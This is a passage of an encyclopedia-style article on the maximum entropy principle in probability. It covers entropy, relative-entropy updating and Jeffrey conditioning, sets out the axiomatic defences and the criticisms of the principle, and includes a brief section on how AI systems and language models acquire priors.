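# Failures of the maximum entropy principle and what they imply for priors in AI systems

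## The maximum entropy principle: constraints, entropy and updating

The maximum entropy principle (MaxEnt) is a rule for assigning probabilities when the available information doesn't determine them. It selects the most spread-out assignment that fits the information, with spread measured by entropy, a quantity from information theory. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle in 1957. Physicists use it to derive the standard formulas of statistical mechanics, statisticians use it to choose starting assumptions, and engineers have built text classifiers on it. Critics object that its answers can depend on how someone describes the problem and sometimes conflict with the ordinary way of learning from evidence. The dispute matters for AI systems because a system that learns from limited data has to start from some assumptions, whether its builders write them down or training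 supplies them.

### Priors and the principle of indifference

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number, zero or greater, and the numbers sum to 1. The outcomes must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them occurs, as with the six faces of a die. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, call the distribution a person holds before receiving a given piece of evidence a prior. When they learn that an event E is true, they revise by conditionalization, replacing each probability P(A) with P(A given E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this procedure into steps. The person sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplies the others by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Someone who gives each face of a die 1/6, and learns that the throw came up even, ends with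 1/3 on each of 2, 4 and 6.

Conditionalization does not specify the prior, and the choice of prior can greatly affect the conclusions drawn from evidence. Suppose a field researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. This observation raises the probability that the next raven will be black under some coherent priors and lowers it under others. Subjective Bayesians accept that result and permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians look for a further rule, traditionally the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when no known reason favours one over another. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, quotes his formulation and his immediate warning that the rule "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions".

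Even where the principle of indifference causes no paradox, it applies only when the reasoner has no information that distinguishes the alternatives. A gambler might know that a loaded die has an expected score of 4.5. The expected score is the sum of each face's value times its probability, and for a fair die it is 3.5. The faces of the loaded die can't all be equally probable, because the high ones must be more probable on the whole. But the gambler doesn't know the probability of any single face, and infinitely many distributions have an expected score of 4.5.

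### From equal probabilities to maximum entropy

Jaynes found his way of choosing among them in communication theory. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes came across Claude Shannon's work on information in the Princeton library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics. Shannon had derived a formula for the uncertainty in a source of messages, and it had the same form as the entropy that physicists had used since Boltzmann and Gibbs. Jaynes's 1957 paper turned this resemblance into a rule of inference. Equal probabilities are still the right choice under total ignorance. Under partial ignorance, the reasoner uses all the available information and nothing else, which in Jaynes's view means choosing the distribution with the highest entropy consistent with that information.

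Those limits are the constraints, which are conditions that a distribution has to satisfy, such as a fixed expected value or a fixed conditional probability. One can think of a constraint as the set of all distributions that satisfy it. Some information is too vague to yield a constraint. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) restricts the method to "testable information", for which a procedure can decide whether any proposed distribution agrees with the information. For example, "There is at least a 90-percent probability that θ > 10" is testable, but the news that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might exceed 100 is not.

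The entropy of a distribution p over a list of outcomes is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and an outcome with probability zero contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin certain to land heads has none. For a list of n outcomes the largest possible value is log n, and only the uniform distribution reaches it. MaxEnt therefore agrees with indifference whenever the reasoner has no constraint beyond the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Defenders of the rule have also derived it from axioms about consistent reasoning. For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum, and the result then depends on the choice of scale, a difficulty that Jaynes himself acknowledged.

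Finding the distribution of greatest entropy is a standard problem in calculus. Let the outcomes have values x₁ to xₙ, and let the constraint fix their expected value at m. Lagrange's method adds each constraint to the quantity to be maximized, with an unknown multiplier in front:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + a(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢxᵢ − m).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero. With natural logarithms this gives −log pᵢ − 1 + a + λxᵢ = 0, and hence

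pᵢ = exp(λxᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(λxᵢ).

The probabilities are proportional to the exponential of λ times the quantity. The constant Z makes them sum to 1, and λ takes the value that makes the mean equal m. Because entropy is strictly concave, the maximum is unique. Each additional constraint of this kind adds a term to the exponent, with its own multiplier.

Jaynes liked to illustrate the formula with a die. If the expected score is 3.5, then λ = 0 and every face has probability 1/6, although a die that shows only ones and sixes, each half the time, would also satisfy the constraint. If the expected score is 4.5, λ is about 0.371, and each additional spot makes a face about exp(0.371) ≈ 1.45 times as probable. The table compares this result with two other distributions that have the same mean.

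| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt, mean 3.5 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | 3.5 | 2.585 |
| MaxEnt, mean 4.5 | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 | 4.5 | 2.328 |
| Heavy six | .100 | .100 | .100 | .100 | .100 | .500 | 4.5 | 2.161 |
| Fours and fives only | 0 | 0 | 0 | .500 | .500 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.000 |

A reasoner who adopted the last row would rule out four faces without evidence. The heavy six is less extreme, but it also assumes a pattern, five equally likely faces and one exception, that a mean of 4.5 does not support. Jaynes argues that the second row adds no such assumptions and leaves the score as uncertain as the constraint allows.

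### Relative entropy and the revision of a prior

Often a reasoner already has a distribution q when a constraint arrives, and q need not be uniform. The natural tool is then relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

Relative entropy, D(p, q), measures how far p lies from the starting distribution q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Minimum relative entropy updating chooses, among the distributions that satisfy the new constraint, the one with the least relative entropy to q. When the constraint fixes a mean, the same calculation as before gives probabilities proportional to q(x) exp(λx). If q is uniform over n outcomes, D(p, q) equals log n minus the entropy of p, so the distribution with the least relative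 entropy is also the one with the most entropy. For the die with mean 4.5, the divergence from the fair die is 2.585 − 2.328, or about 0.257 bits. If q gives an outcome probability zero and p does not, the divergence is infinite, so this kind of update can never give a positive probability to an outcome that q rules out.

Between conditionalization and this general rule lies a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence. Suppose that an observer glimpses a fair die in poor light and comes away 80 percent confident that it shows an even number. No event on the list has become certain, so there is nothing to condition on. Under Jeffrey conditioning the observer assigns the new probabilities to the cells of a partition, here 0.8 to "even" and 0.2 to "odd", and leaves the proportions within each cell as they were. Each even face goes to 0.8/3, or about .267, and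 each odd face to about .067. In general, if the cells U₁ to Uₖ receive new probabilities α₁ to αₖ, the new probability of any event V is

α₁P(V given U₁) + … + αₖP(V given Uₖ).

Raising the 0.8 to 1 gives ordinary conditionalization on "even". Conditionalization is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which one cell has probability 1.

Jeffrey's rule is in turn a special case of minimum relative entropy updating, as Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, note in setting out the three methods. The reason becomes visible when one splits the divergence into two parts, one for the cells and one for what happens inside them:

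D(p, q) = Σ αᵢ log( αᵢ / q(Uᵢ) ) + Σ αᵢ D( p given Uᵢ, q given Uᵢ ).

The constraint fixes every αᵢ, so the first sum is constant. The second sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities within each cell keep their old proportions, as Jeffrey's rule requires. The general method also applies to constraints that do not assign probabilities to the cells of a partition. For example, a mean of 4.5 does not fix the probability of "even", "six" or any other event, so Jeffrey's formula cannot be applied.

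Caticha and Giffin (2006), in a different paper also titled *Updating Probabilities*, derive Bayesian updating on data from the same method. They start from a joint distribution over the data and the unknown quantity, and impose the constraint that the data have their observed value with certainty. Maximizing entropy relative to the old joint distribution then gives the unknown quantity its old probabilities conditional on that value, as conditionalization does. They conclude that entropy maximization and Bayesian updating are completely compatible.

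Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, extends Jeffrey's rule to evidence that sets only lower bounds on some probabilities, and shows that the update he regards as correct there need not minimize relative entropy. In his view it is "simply a fluke" that the two rules agree on Jeffrey's original cases. This doesn't affect the algebra above, but Wagner denies that agreement on the easy cases is a reason to trust relative entropy minimization on the hard ones. He is right on that narrow point, because a rule can contain conditionalization as a special case and still give wrong answers outside it.

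### Choosing a prior and revising one

Caticha and Giffin distinguish the older MaxEnt method, designed to assign probabilities, from minimum relative entropy updating, designed to update them. The two methods give the same numbers when the starting distribution is uniform, but they can otherwise differ widely, as the heavy-six distribution in the table shows. A reasoner with no earlier opinion who learns only that the mean is 4.5 adopts the MaxEnt distribution and gives six a probability of .347. A reasoner who already holds the heavy-six distribution, perhaps after inspecting the die, and then learns that the mean is 4.5 keeps six at .5, because the old distribution already satisfies the constraint.

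Jaynes's example in *Prior Probabilities* illustrates the first job, setting a prior. An impurity atom may sit at any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray measurements have shown that the cosine of a certain angle, which depends on the site, averaged 0.3 over many earlier cases. Jaynes treats this average as an expected value and finds site probabilities proportional to exp(0.63 × the cosine). He uses this distribution as the prior for an experiment that fires neutrons at the crystal and counts how many bounce back, and from then on he updates only by Bayes' theorem. The constraint is weak, because it barely changes the expected value of the squared sine of the angle, on which the chance of reflection depends. That value is 0.48, against 0.50 if all sites were equally probable. It would have been 0.09 if the average cosine had been 0.95.

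The objections to maximum entropy apply differently to choosing a first prior and revising an existing one. Choosing a first prior requires a list of outcomes to spread the probability over, so a reasoner who lists seven outcomes starts with different equal shares from a colleague who lists six. This problem affects revision less, because the existing prior already fixes how much probability is divided among any finer outcomes. But revision by relative entropy competes directly with conditionalization, and someone who uses entropy only to choose a first prior could accept every criticism of entropy as a way of learning.

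Critics raise three main objections. First, MaxEnt's answer to a problem can change when someone describes the same problem with a different partition, language or parameter. Second, in the Judy Benjamin problem, a lost soldier learns only a conditional probability about one half of the map, but minimizing relative entropy makes her more confident that she is in the other half. Third, when the message that conveys a constraint is itself an event that one could condition on, conditioning on it usually gives a different answer from minimizing relative entropy.

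For an AI system, "prior" can mean a distribution that its builders write down (a designed prior) or the expectations that a trained model shows before it sees the evidence in a given case (a learned prior). Prior-fitted networks, which *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) extends to natural language, use a designed prior. Researchers specify a distribution, draw synthetic samples from it and train a network on them, so that the network approximates Bayesian inference on real data it has never seen. A language model is trained to predict text, without a specified prior. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a pretrained model does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule to a written-down prior when it learns from examples in a prompt, but it inherits the assumptions of its training mixture. Researchers can still measure these assumptions. *Variable names provide priors* (2026)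 gave language models numerical examples that fitted two relations equally well, and the models' predictions typically followed the relation that the variable names suggested. When the researchers swapped the names, the median prediction reversed direction in all 25 tasks, and when they made the names anonymous, the preference nearly disappeared. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that language models rely heavily on a prior over single words at the start of a passage. This reliance falls as context accumulates and jumps back up when the text switches to another passage midway.

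## The case for maximum entropy as a rule of rational belief

Jaynes defended MaxEnt as the way to avoid claiming knowledge one lacks. In his 1957 paper, he called the choice of any other distribution an "arbitrary assumption of information which by hypothesis we do not have" (quoted in Williamson 2023, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*). A gambler who adopted the heavy-six distribution for the loaded die (.5 for a six, .1 for each other face) would be making such an assumption. Jaynes described the MaxEnt distribution, by contrast, as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

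This argument works only if entropy measures missing information in the ordinary sense of the word, and some information theorists have denied that it does. Richard Hamming pointed out that, by the mathematical definition, the most informative book is one whose type is completely random. Hunter (2013), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, replies that Hamming's example confuses information about the text with information about the world. Someone reading a page of random letters learns a great deal about which letters are on the page but nothing about the world, which is what people mostly read to learn about. The same measure of information applies in both cases, but to different sets of possibilities. Hunter then argues that the measure should be logarithmic because learning that two independent events have both occurred should give as much information as the sum of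 what we get from learning of each separately. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums, so learning of an event with probability p gives −log p units of information. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the outcomes.

Hunter considers this the best argument for MaxEnt. Its weak point is that it relies on the ordinary average. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi used other kinds of average and obtained a family of entropies that also add up over independent events. Maximizing one of these usually selects a different distribution than maximizing Shannon's entropy does, so a defender of MaxEnt has to explain why Shannon's is the one to maximize.

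### Counting the sequences that fit

Jaynes had another argument, which relies on counting and needs no information theory. He presented it as the concentration theorem in *On the Rationale of Maximum-Entropy Methods* (1982). Suppose someone throws a die ten times and reports only that the average was 4.5. Five fours and five fives give that average and can occur in 252 different orders. One throw of each face from 1 to 5, together with five sixes, gives the same average but can occur in 30,240 orders. In general, the number of orders grows roughly as 2 to the power NH, where N is the number of throws and H is the entropy of the observed frequencies in bits. Over many throws, a small difference in entropy therefore produces an enormous difference in the number of orders. Over a thousand throws, sequences with the MaxEnt frequencies outnumber those with half sixes and a tenth of each other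 face by a factor of about 10⁵⁰.

The theorem states how tightly the sequences cluster around the maximum entropy. Take all the sequences of N throws that satisfy the constraint, and for each one compute how far the entropy of its frequencies falls short of the maximum, in natural logarithms. For large N, twice N times this shortfall follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of outcomes minus the number of constraints minus one. The die has 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and 95 percent of that distribution lies below 9.49. So for a thousand throws, 95 percent of the sequences that average 4.5 have an entropy within 9.49/2000 of the maximum, or between 2.321 and 2.328 bits. The heavy six has an entropy of 2.161 bits, which is well below this range.

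The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld doubted that a fact about long sequences justifies a judgement about a single case. Turning the count of sequences into a probability requires an assumption, and the natural one is that all 6¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences are equally probable beforehand. A throw picked at random from the recorded thousand then has a probability of about .347 of being a six. But the same assumption makes the throws independent and the die fair, so throw number 1,001 has a probability of 1/6 of being a six, whatever the first thousand showed. The theorem thus supports the MaxEnt distribution as a guess about the recorded throws, but the gambler usually wants to know about the next one. She also started from an expected value, whereas the theorem starts from an observed average. Jaynes argued for treating the one as the other, but Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy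 principle*, finds his argument unsatisfactory.

### Guarding against the worst case

A defence that does apply to a single throw is that MaxEnt gives the safest forecast. Suppose a forecaster has to announce a distribution p before the throw and receives a penalty of −log p(x), called the logarithmic loss, if face x comes up. The penalty is zero if she gave that face a probability of 1 and infinite if she gave it a probability of 0. She knows only that the true distribution has a mean of 4.5. The table gives her expected loss, in bits, for four announcements. The last column gives the highest expected loss over all distributions with that mean.

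| Announced distribution | Truth: MaxEnt | Truth: heavy six | Truth: fours and fives only | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.585 | 2.585 | 2.585 | 2.585 |
| MaxEnt, mean 4.5 | 2.328 | 2.328 | 2.328 | 2.328 |
| Heavy six | 2.515 | 2.161 | 3.322 | 3.322 |
| Fours and fives only | infinite | infinite | 1.000 | infinite |

Announcing the MaxEnt distribution gives the forecaster the lowest worst-case expected loss. The MaxEnt probabilities have the form exp(λx)/Z, so the penalty for face x is log Z − λx. Its expected value depends on the truth only through the mean, which the constraint fixes. The forecaster therefore expects the same loss, equal to the maximum entropy, whichever admissible distribution is true. If she announces some other distribution q and the truth is the MaxEnt distribution p, her expected loss is the entropy of p plus the relative entropy D(p, q). The relative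 entropy is greater than zero, so q has a higher worst-case expected loss than p.

Flemming Topsøe proved a result of this kind in 1979. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid extended it to other ways of penalizing forecasts in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004). Each suitable loss has its own entropy, and maximizing that entropy gives the safest forecast for that loss. This generality helps explain why MaxEnt works, but it also weakens the case for Shannon's entropy, because the safest forecast depends on which loss the forecaster wants to guard against. Weather forecasters, for example, often use the Brier score, a quadratic penalty. For a die with a mean of 4.5, the probabilities in the forecast with the lowest worst-case Brier score rise in a straight line, from .024 for a one to .310 for a six.

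### Williamson's objective Bayesianism

The philosopher Jon Williamson gives a reason for choosing the logarithmic loss, as part of a broader theory of rational belief. Williamson requires degrees of belief to meet three norms:

- They obey the laws of probability. Someone's confidence that the next card is black should equal her confidence that it is a spade plus her confidence that it is a club.
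- They fit the evidence, and in particular they match any physical probabilities that the evidence establishes. Someone who has established that the deck is complete should give a club .25.
- Otherwise they are as even as possible. If an experiment has four possible outcomes and the only thing known is that the first has a probability of .1, the other three should get .3 each.

MaxEnt makes the third norm precise, and the second norm supplies the constraints. To apply the norms to statements with "all" and "some", Williamson extends the rule to infinite languages. For example, a person who is 70 percent sure that everything has a certain property, and has no other information, should be 85 percent sure that a given object has it. If the general statement is false, she has no reason to lean either way about that object, so she adds half of the remaining 30 percent.

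Williamson defends the norms by the losses that beliefs may lead to. Beliefs that break the laws of probability expose a person to a set of bets that she is certain to lose. For the other two norms, he asks what loss a person should anticipate when she doesn't yet know what decisions she will face. He proposes five conditions on this default loss:

- It is zero when she fully believes the statement that turns out to be true.
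- It rises as her confidence in that statement falls.
- It depends on nothing except that confidence.
- It adds up over independent subjects.
- It does not depend on which list of alternatives the statement appears in.

Only a multiple of −log P meets all five. The Brier score fails the third, because it also depends on how the forecaster divided her remaining confidence among the false alternatives. Assuming logarithmic loss, Williamson generalizes Topsøe's theorem to his richer languages. He proves it for constraints expressible without "all" or "some", and how far it holds beyond them is an open question.

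The argument is strongest for someone who has no idea what her beliefs will be used for. A bookmaker or a doctor often knows which mistakes would do the most harm and can prepare for them. The worst-case standard is also demanding. A forecaster who announces the heavy six will expect a loss of only 2.161 bits if she is right, and a slight suspicion that the die favours sixes might make the risk worth taking. Williamson would reply that if the suspicion rests on evidence, it belongs among the constraints, and that if it doesn't, she should not act on it. That reply works only if every reasonable hunch can become a constraint.

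Williamson's theory also differs from Jaynes's in its second norm, which depends on physical probabilities, a notion Jaynes rejected. Jaynes used MaxEnt to set a prior and then updated it by Bayes' theorem, whereas Williamson recomputes the whole distribution from the new total evidence. If a sample justifies confidence that the probability of success lies between .7 and .8, his reasoner adds that interval to her constraints and adopts .7 for the next trial, because it is the value in that interval closest to .5. His method still agrees with conditionalization when a reasoner starts from the uniform distribution and learns a plain statement that had a positive probability.

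Subjective Bayesians would object that no rule needs to select a single distribution. Williamson answers that their view allows any coherent prior and so leaves most inferences undetermined. A reasoner who keeps every distribution that fits the evidence avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but she can often conclude only that a probability lies between 0 and 1. Williamson takes the basic possibilities to be those that the reasoner's language can express because, he argues, languages evolve to describe the world efficiently and so contain some evidence about it.

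### Consistency axioms

The engineers John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried in 1980 to derive the rule without any appeal to information or loss. They started from the idea that if someone can take the same information into account in two ways, both ways should lead to the same result. They turned this idea into four axioms about a method that takes an old distribution and new constraints and returns a new distribution:

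- Uniqueness: the method returns a single answer.
- Invariance: a change of coordinates, such as measuring a length in inches instead of centimetres, does not change the answer.
- System independence: given separate information about two independent systems, such as a die and a coin, it makes no difference whether the reasoner treats them one at a time or together.
- Subset independence: given separate information about each of several exclusive groups of outcomes, it makes no difference whether the reasoner works out the proportions within a group on its own or as part of the whole.

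Shore and Johnson assume that the method minimizes some function of the old and new distributions, and that the information consists of expected values. They then argue that any such method that satisfies the axioms gives the same answers as minimum relative entropy updating, which is equivalent to MaxEnt when the old distribution is uniform.

Subset independence is disputable, even though the axioms look modest. It requires the proportions within each group to stay the same when new information concerns only the probabilities of the groups, as in Jeffrey conditioning. Hunter presents a counterexample from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose a person learns that a coin has a physical probability of 2/3 of landing heads on the next flip. Her information concerns only the probabilities of heads and tails, but it should make her doubt that the coin came from the US mint, even if she supposes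 that the flip lands heads. So her probability that the coin came from the mint, given heads, should fall, whereas subset independence requires it to stay the same.

Hunter adds a case about action, in which a man must choose between two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a princess. He hears growling behind the first door and becomes 80 percent confident that the tiger is there. This makes him less likely to open that door, even supposing the tiger is behind it, because his choice depends on what he believes and not on where the tiger is. Under subset independence, the probability that he opens the first door, given that the tiger is behind it, should not have changed.

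Hunter thinks that a defender of MaxEnt can answer these cases, but he seems right to conclude from them that an axiomatic proof is only as convincing as its axioms. Someone who believes in subset independence mainly because relative entropy satisfies it can't use it to argue for relative entropy. In the coin case, the obvious repair is to include the coin's physical probability among the possibilities from the start, so that the new information is about more than heads and tails. This repair preserves the axiom by limiting the problems it applies to.

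In *A Note on the Inevitability of Maximum Entropy* (1990), Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská start from principles that they regard as common sense, without assuming that the method maximizes or minimizes anything. They define an inference process as any rule that picks, for each consistent set of linear constraints on the probabilities of finitely many possibilities, one distribution that satisfies the constraints. Under their principles, two sets of constraints that allow the same distributions should give the same answer. Renaming the possibilities should not change their probabilities. Information on an unrelated subject should make no difference, and neither should being told something that one already believes. The process should rule out a possibility only if the constraints do, and a slight change in the constraints should change the answer only slightly. If the constraints connect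 two events only through a third, the process should treat the two as independent given the third.

Paris and Vencovská proved that MaxEnt is the only process that obeys all their principles. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, later argued that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterize it, "within the rather narrow context in which we work". In that context, the reasoner's knowledge consists entirely of the listed constraints, and she has already fixed a finite set of possibilities, which Paris defends as part of what she knows. Within those limits, the result is more impressive than Shore and Johnson's, because it doesn't require assuming that rational belief optimizes a quantity. But the principles about unrelated subjects and independence are substantive, because they require the reasoner to assume that things are unconnected when she has no information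 about a connection.

### Do the axioms really single out Shannon's entropy?

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink examined these proofs and concluded that they do not establish uniqueness. According to Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, the proofs either contain flaws or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and the reasonable part of the axioms also admits Rényi's entropies. For a positive number α other than 1, the Rényi entropy of order α is

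H_α(p) = log( Σ p(x)^α ) / (1 − α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon's entropy. Maximizing the entropy of order 2 means minimizing the sum of the squared probabilities. For the die with a mean of 4.5, this gives the same straight-line distribution that was safest under the Brier score, with a probability of .310 for a six instead of the .347 from maximizing Shannon's entropy. If Uffink is right, a reasoner who adopts .310 violates no consistency requirement.

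The dispute is over how to read system independence. On the weaker reading, the reasoner knows that two systems are independent, so she considers only joint distributions in which the probabilities multiply. All of Rényi's entropies satisfy this requirement, because the entropy of the pair is then the sum of the separate entropies, and maximizing each one maximizes the sum. On the stronger reading, she has no information about a connection between the systems and considers every joint distribution, and the method itself must select one in which the probabilities multiply. Only Shannon's entropy satisfies this stronger requirement in general.

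For example, a reasoner might know that rain in Oslo tomorrow and a late train in Rome each have probability .7, but know nothing about any connection between the two. The table shows the joint distribution that each entropy measure selects.

| Entropy maximized | Rain and late train | Rain only | Late train only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | .49 | .21 | .21 | .09 |
| Rényi, order 2 | .45 | .25 | .25 | .05 |

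Under the order-2 rule, news that Oslo stayed dry would raise the probability of a late train in Rome from .7 to .83. Most people would call that absurd, and it is a good reason to prefer Shannon's entropy. But the order-2 distribution is consistent and satisfies both constraints. It instead violates the expectation that unrelated things are independent until there is evidence otherwise.

Caticha and Giffin accept Uffink's point about the weaker reading and try to derive a unique entropy from it. They prove that the weaker requirement leaves a family of relative entropies with one free parameter, η, where η = 0 gives the logarithmic entropy. They argue that η can't depend on the person, because two people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusion. It also can't vary between systems. A system on Earth and one in a distant galaxy are independent, and a reasoner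 can consistently treat the two together only if both have the same η. Since this holds for any pair of independent systems, η must be a universal constant. They use experiment to find its value. Jaynes had derived statistical mechanics from the logarithmic entropy, and the theory's predictions for systems near thermal equilibrium have succeeded everywhere, so they conclude that η is 0.

This answer assumes that one rule of inference applies to every subject, which Uffink need not accept. It also replaces a claim about what consistency requires with a claim about what has worked in physics. The success of thermodynamics is strong evidence that the logarithmic entropy suits gases and magnets, but much weaker evidence about how a gambler should reason from a single expected score.

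Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, returns to the stronger reading: if the prior treats two systems as independent and the new information does not mention a connection, the updated distribution should treat them as independent too. This is a design choice, and he writes that it "is not a consistency requirement". He justifies it on the grounds that nobody could do science without being able to study one part of the world and ignore most of the rest. He also notes that in problems with large numbers of independent systems, ordinary probability theory gives the answer without any entropy, and only the logarithmic entropy agrees with it. His defence is better than the appeal to thermodynamics because he states the assumption and gives a reason for it. It supports only the claim that MaxEnt is a well-designed tool, which is weaker than what Shore and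 Johnson claimed.

A theorem in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, June 2026) derives relative entropy in another way. The paper starts by requiring that a method give the same answer to equivalent versions of a problem. Its example is a building in which the reasoner has to estimate the number of people in each room. Information about the first floor should not affect the estimates for the other floors if nothing connects them. If the information concerns only the totals for each floor, the method should give the same totals as it would if the problem did not include rooms. It should also divide a floor's total among its rooms in the same proportions, whatever the total is.

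Trésor and colleagues prove that any method meeting these requirements must minimize a divergence from a prior, which can be any f-divergence. The f-divergences have the form Σ p f(q/p), where f is strictly convex, and relative entropy is the case f = −log. Every method in this family agrees with conditionalization when the reasoner learns that an event is certain, so that agreement doesn't single out relative entropy. A further requirement separates information about a floor's total from information about the proportions among its rooms. It narrows the family to the α-divergences but doesn't rule out Rényi's alternatives.

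Uffink's alternatives are finally excluded by a requirement about reweighting. Suppose each room has its own rent per occupant, so the building can be described by the rent from each room as well as by the number of people in it. The method must still obey the earlier requirements after any such change of positive weights, though possibly with a different prior, and different weightings of the same information must lead to the same answer. Among the α-divergences, only relative entropy meets this condition. Trésor and colleagues point out that none of Shore and Johnson's axioms controls reweighting, which explains why those axioms did not rule out Uffink's alternatives.

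The theorem therefore answers Uffink by adding a premise, and his criticism still applies to the older proofs. The new premise also seems easier to dispute than the others. Renaming the rooms or omitting them clearly gives another description of the same problem. Multiplying each count by a rent changes the quantity the numbers measure, and a critic could reasonably deny that a method must treat the two problems alike. The advantage over earlier axiomatizations is that the critic now knows exactly which premise to deny. The theorem also covers continuous quantities, unlike the proofs of Shore and Johnson and of Paris and Vencovská.

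So far, the theorem supports updating any prior by minimizing relative entropy. To obtain MaxEnt itself, Trésor and colleagues must also assume that swapping the names of the outcomes never matters, which forces the prior to be uniform. They identify this assumption with the old principle of indifference and conclude that maximum entropy is "not a neutral choice among priors but a definite logical commitment". The assumption can be used only for finite lists of outcomes, because a general continuous space has no single distribution that counts as uniform. A reasoner who sees a relevant difference between the outcomes, or doubts that her list divides them up correctly, could accept the rest of the proof and still refuse to use MaxEnt to choose a first prior.

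## The case for conditioning on what was observed, and for keeping a set of distributions

The arguments for MaxEnt start from a constraint, such as an expected score of 4.5 on a die. In practice nobody observes an expected score. Someone throws the die repeatedly and reports the average, and the reasoner has to turn that report into a constraint before she can maximize entropy. Conditionalizers hold that a report is an event like any other, so the reasoner should instead add the possible reports to her list of possibilities and condition on the one she received. Other critics accept constraints but see no good reason to pick one of the many distributions that satisfy them, so they keep the whole set.

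### From an observed average to an expected value

In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink focuses on constraint rules, which are procedures for turning data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink points out that other rules lead MaxEnt to very different probabilities, and that the choice of rule is crucial to whether MaxEnt conflicts with conditionalization.

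The usual rule ignores sample size. Suppose one gambler throws a die 10 times, another throws a similar die 10,000 times, and both get an average of 4.5. Both adopt the same constraint, so MaxEnt gives both a probability of .347 for a six on the next throw. But the second gambler has much stronger evidence that the die is biased. A fair die averages 4.5 or more in about 4 percent of runs of 10 throws. Over 10,000 throws, an average of 4.5 is more than 58 standard deviations above a fair die's expected average.

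Conditionalization gives the two gamblers different probabilities. Suppose each was 99 percent sure beforehand that the die was fair, and 1 percent sure that it was loaded with the MaxEnt probabilities for a mean of 4.5. The relative entropy of the loaded die with respect to the fair one is about 0.257 bits, so any sequence of N throws that averages 4.5 is 2 to the power 0.257N times as probable with the loaded die as with the fair one. For the first gambler's 10 throws, this factor is about 5.9, which raises the probability that the die is loaded from .01 to .057, and the probability of a six on the next throw from .167 to .177. For the second gambler's 10,000 throws, the factor has more than 770 digits, so he can be practically certain that the die is loaded.

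A defender of MaxEnt could adopt a better constraint rule, such as requiring only that the expected score lie within some margin of the observed average, with the margin shrinking as the sample grows. The table shows the probability of a six under several rules. The margins are multiples of the standard deviation of a fair die's average, which is 0.54 for 10 throws and 0.017 for 10,000.

| Method | 10 throws | 10,000 throws |
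|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt, expected score exactly 4.5 | .347 | .347 |
| MaxEnt, within 1.5 standard deviations of 4.5 | .195 | .342 |
| MaxEnt, within 2 standard deviations of 4.5 | .167 | .340 |
| Conditionalization, 1 percent prior suspicion | .177 | .347 |

The margins solve most of the problem, but MaxEnt doesn't determine how wide they should be. The conditionalizer also has to choose a number, her 1 percent suspicion. Her advantage is that this number describes an opinion about dice that she can defend or revise, whereas the width of the margin is a convention.

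The usual rule, which sets the expected value equal to the observed average, does worst with very small samples. Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, compared MaxEnt with several Bayesian models of dice. If someone throws a die once and reports an average of 5, the throw was certainly a five. MaxEnt gives a five .255 and a six .478, which is wrong for the reported throw and far too confident for the next one. With six throws averaging 5, MaxEnt still gives the next throw a .478 chance of being a six, while a Bayesian who began with a flat prior over all possible loadings gives it .300. The Bayesian's distribution also has higher entropy, 1.69 nats against 1.37, so it is less committed by Jaynes's own measure. Its entropy can be higher because its expected score is below 5, while MaxEnt requires an expected score of exactly 5.

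Bayesian conditioning and MaxEnt can disagree even when the sample is large. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, consider a three-sided die, numbered 1 to 3, that averages 2.2 over a very long run. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior over loadings and learns only this average assigns a probability of .400 to a three. MaxEnt gives .438. Porta Mana describes a different prior over loadings that reproduces the MaxEnt answer in the limit, for new throws as well as old ones. A gambler who uses MaxEnt on a long run of throws therefore reasons as if she held something like that prior, which she may have no reason to hold.

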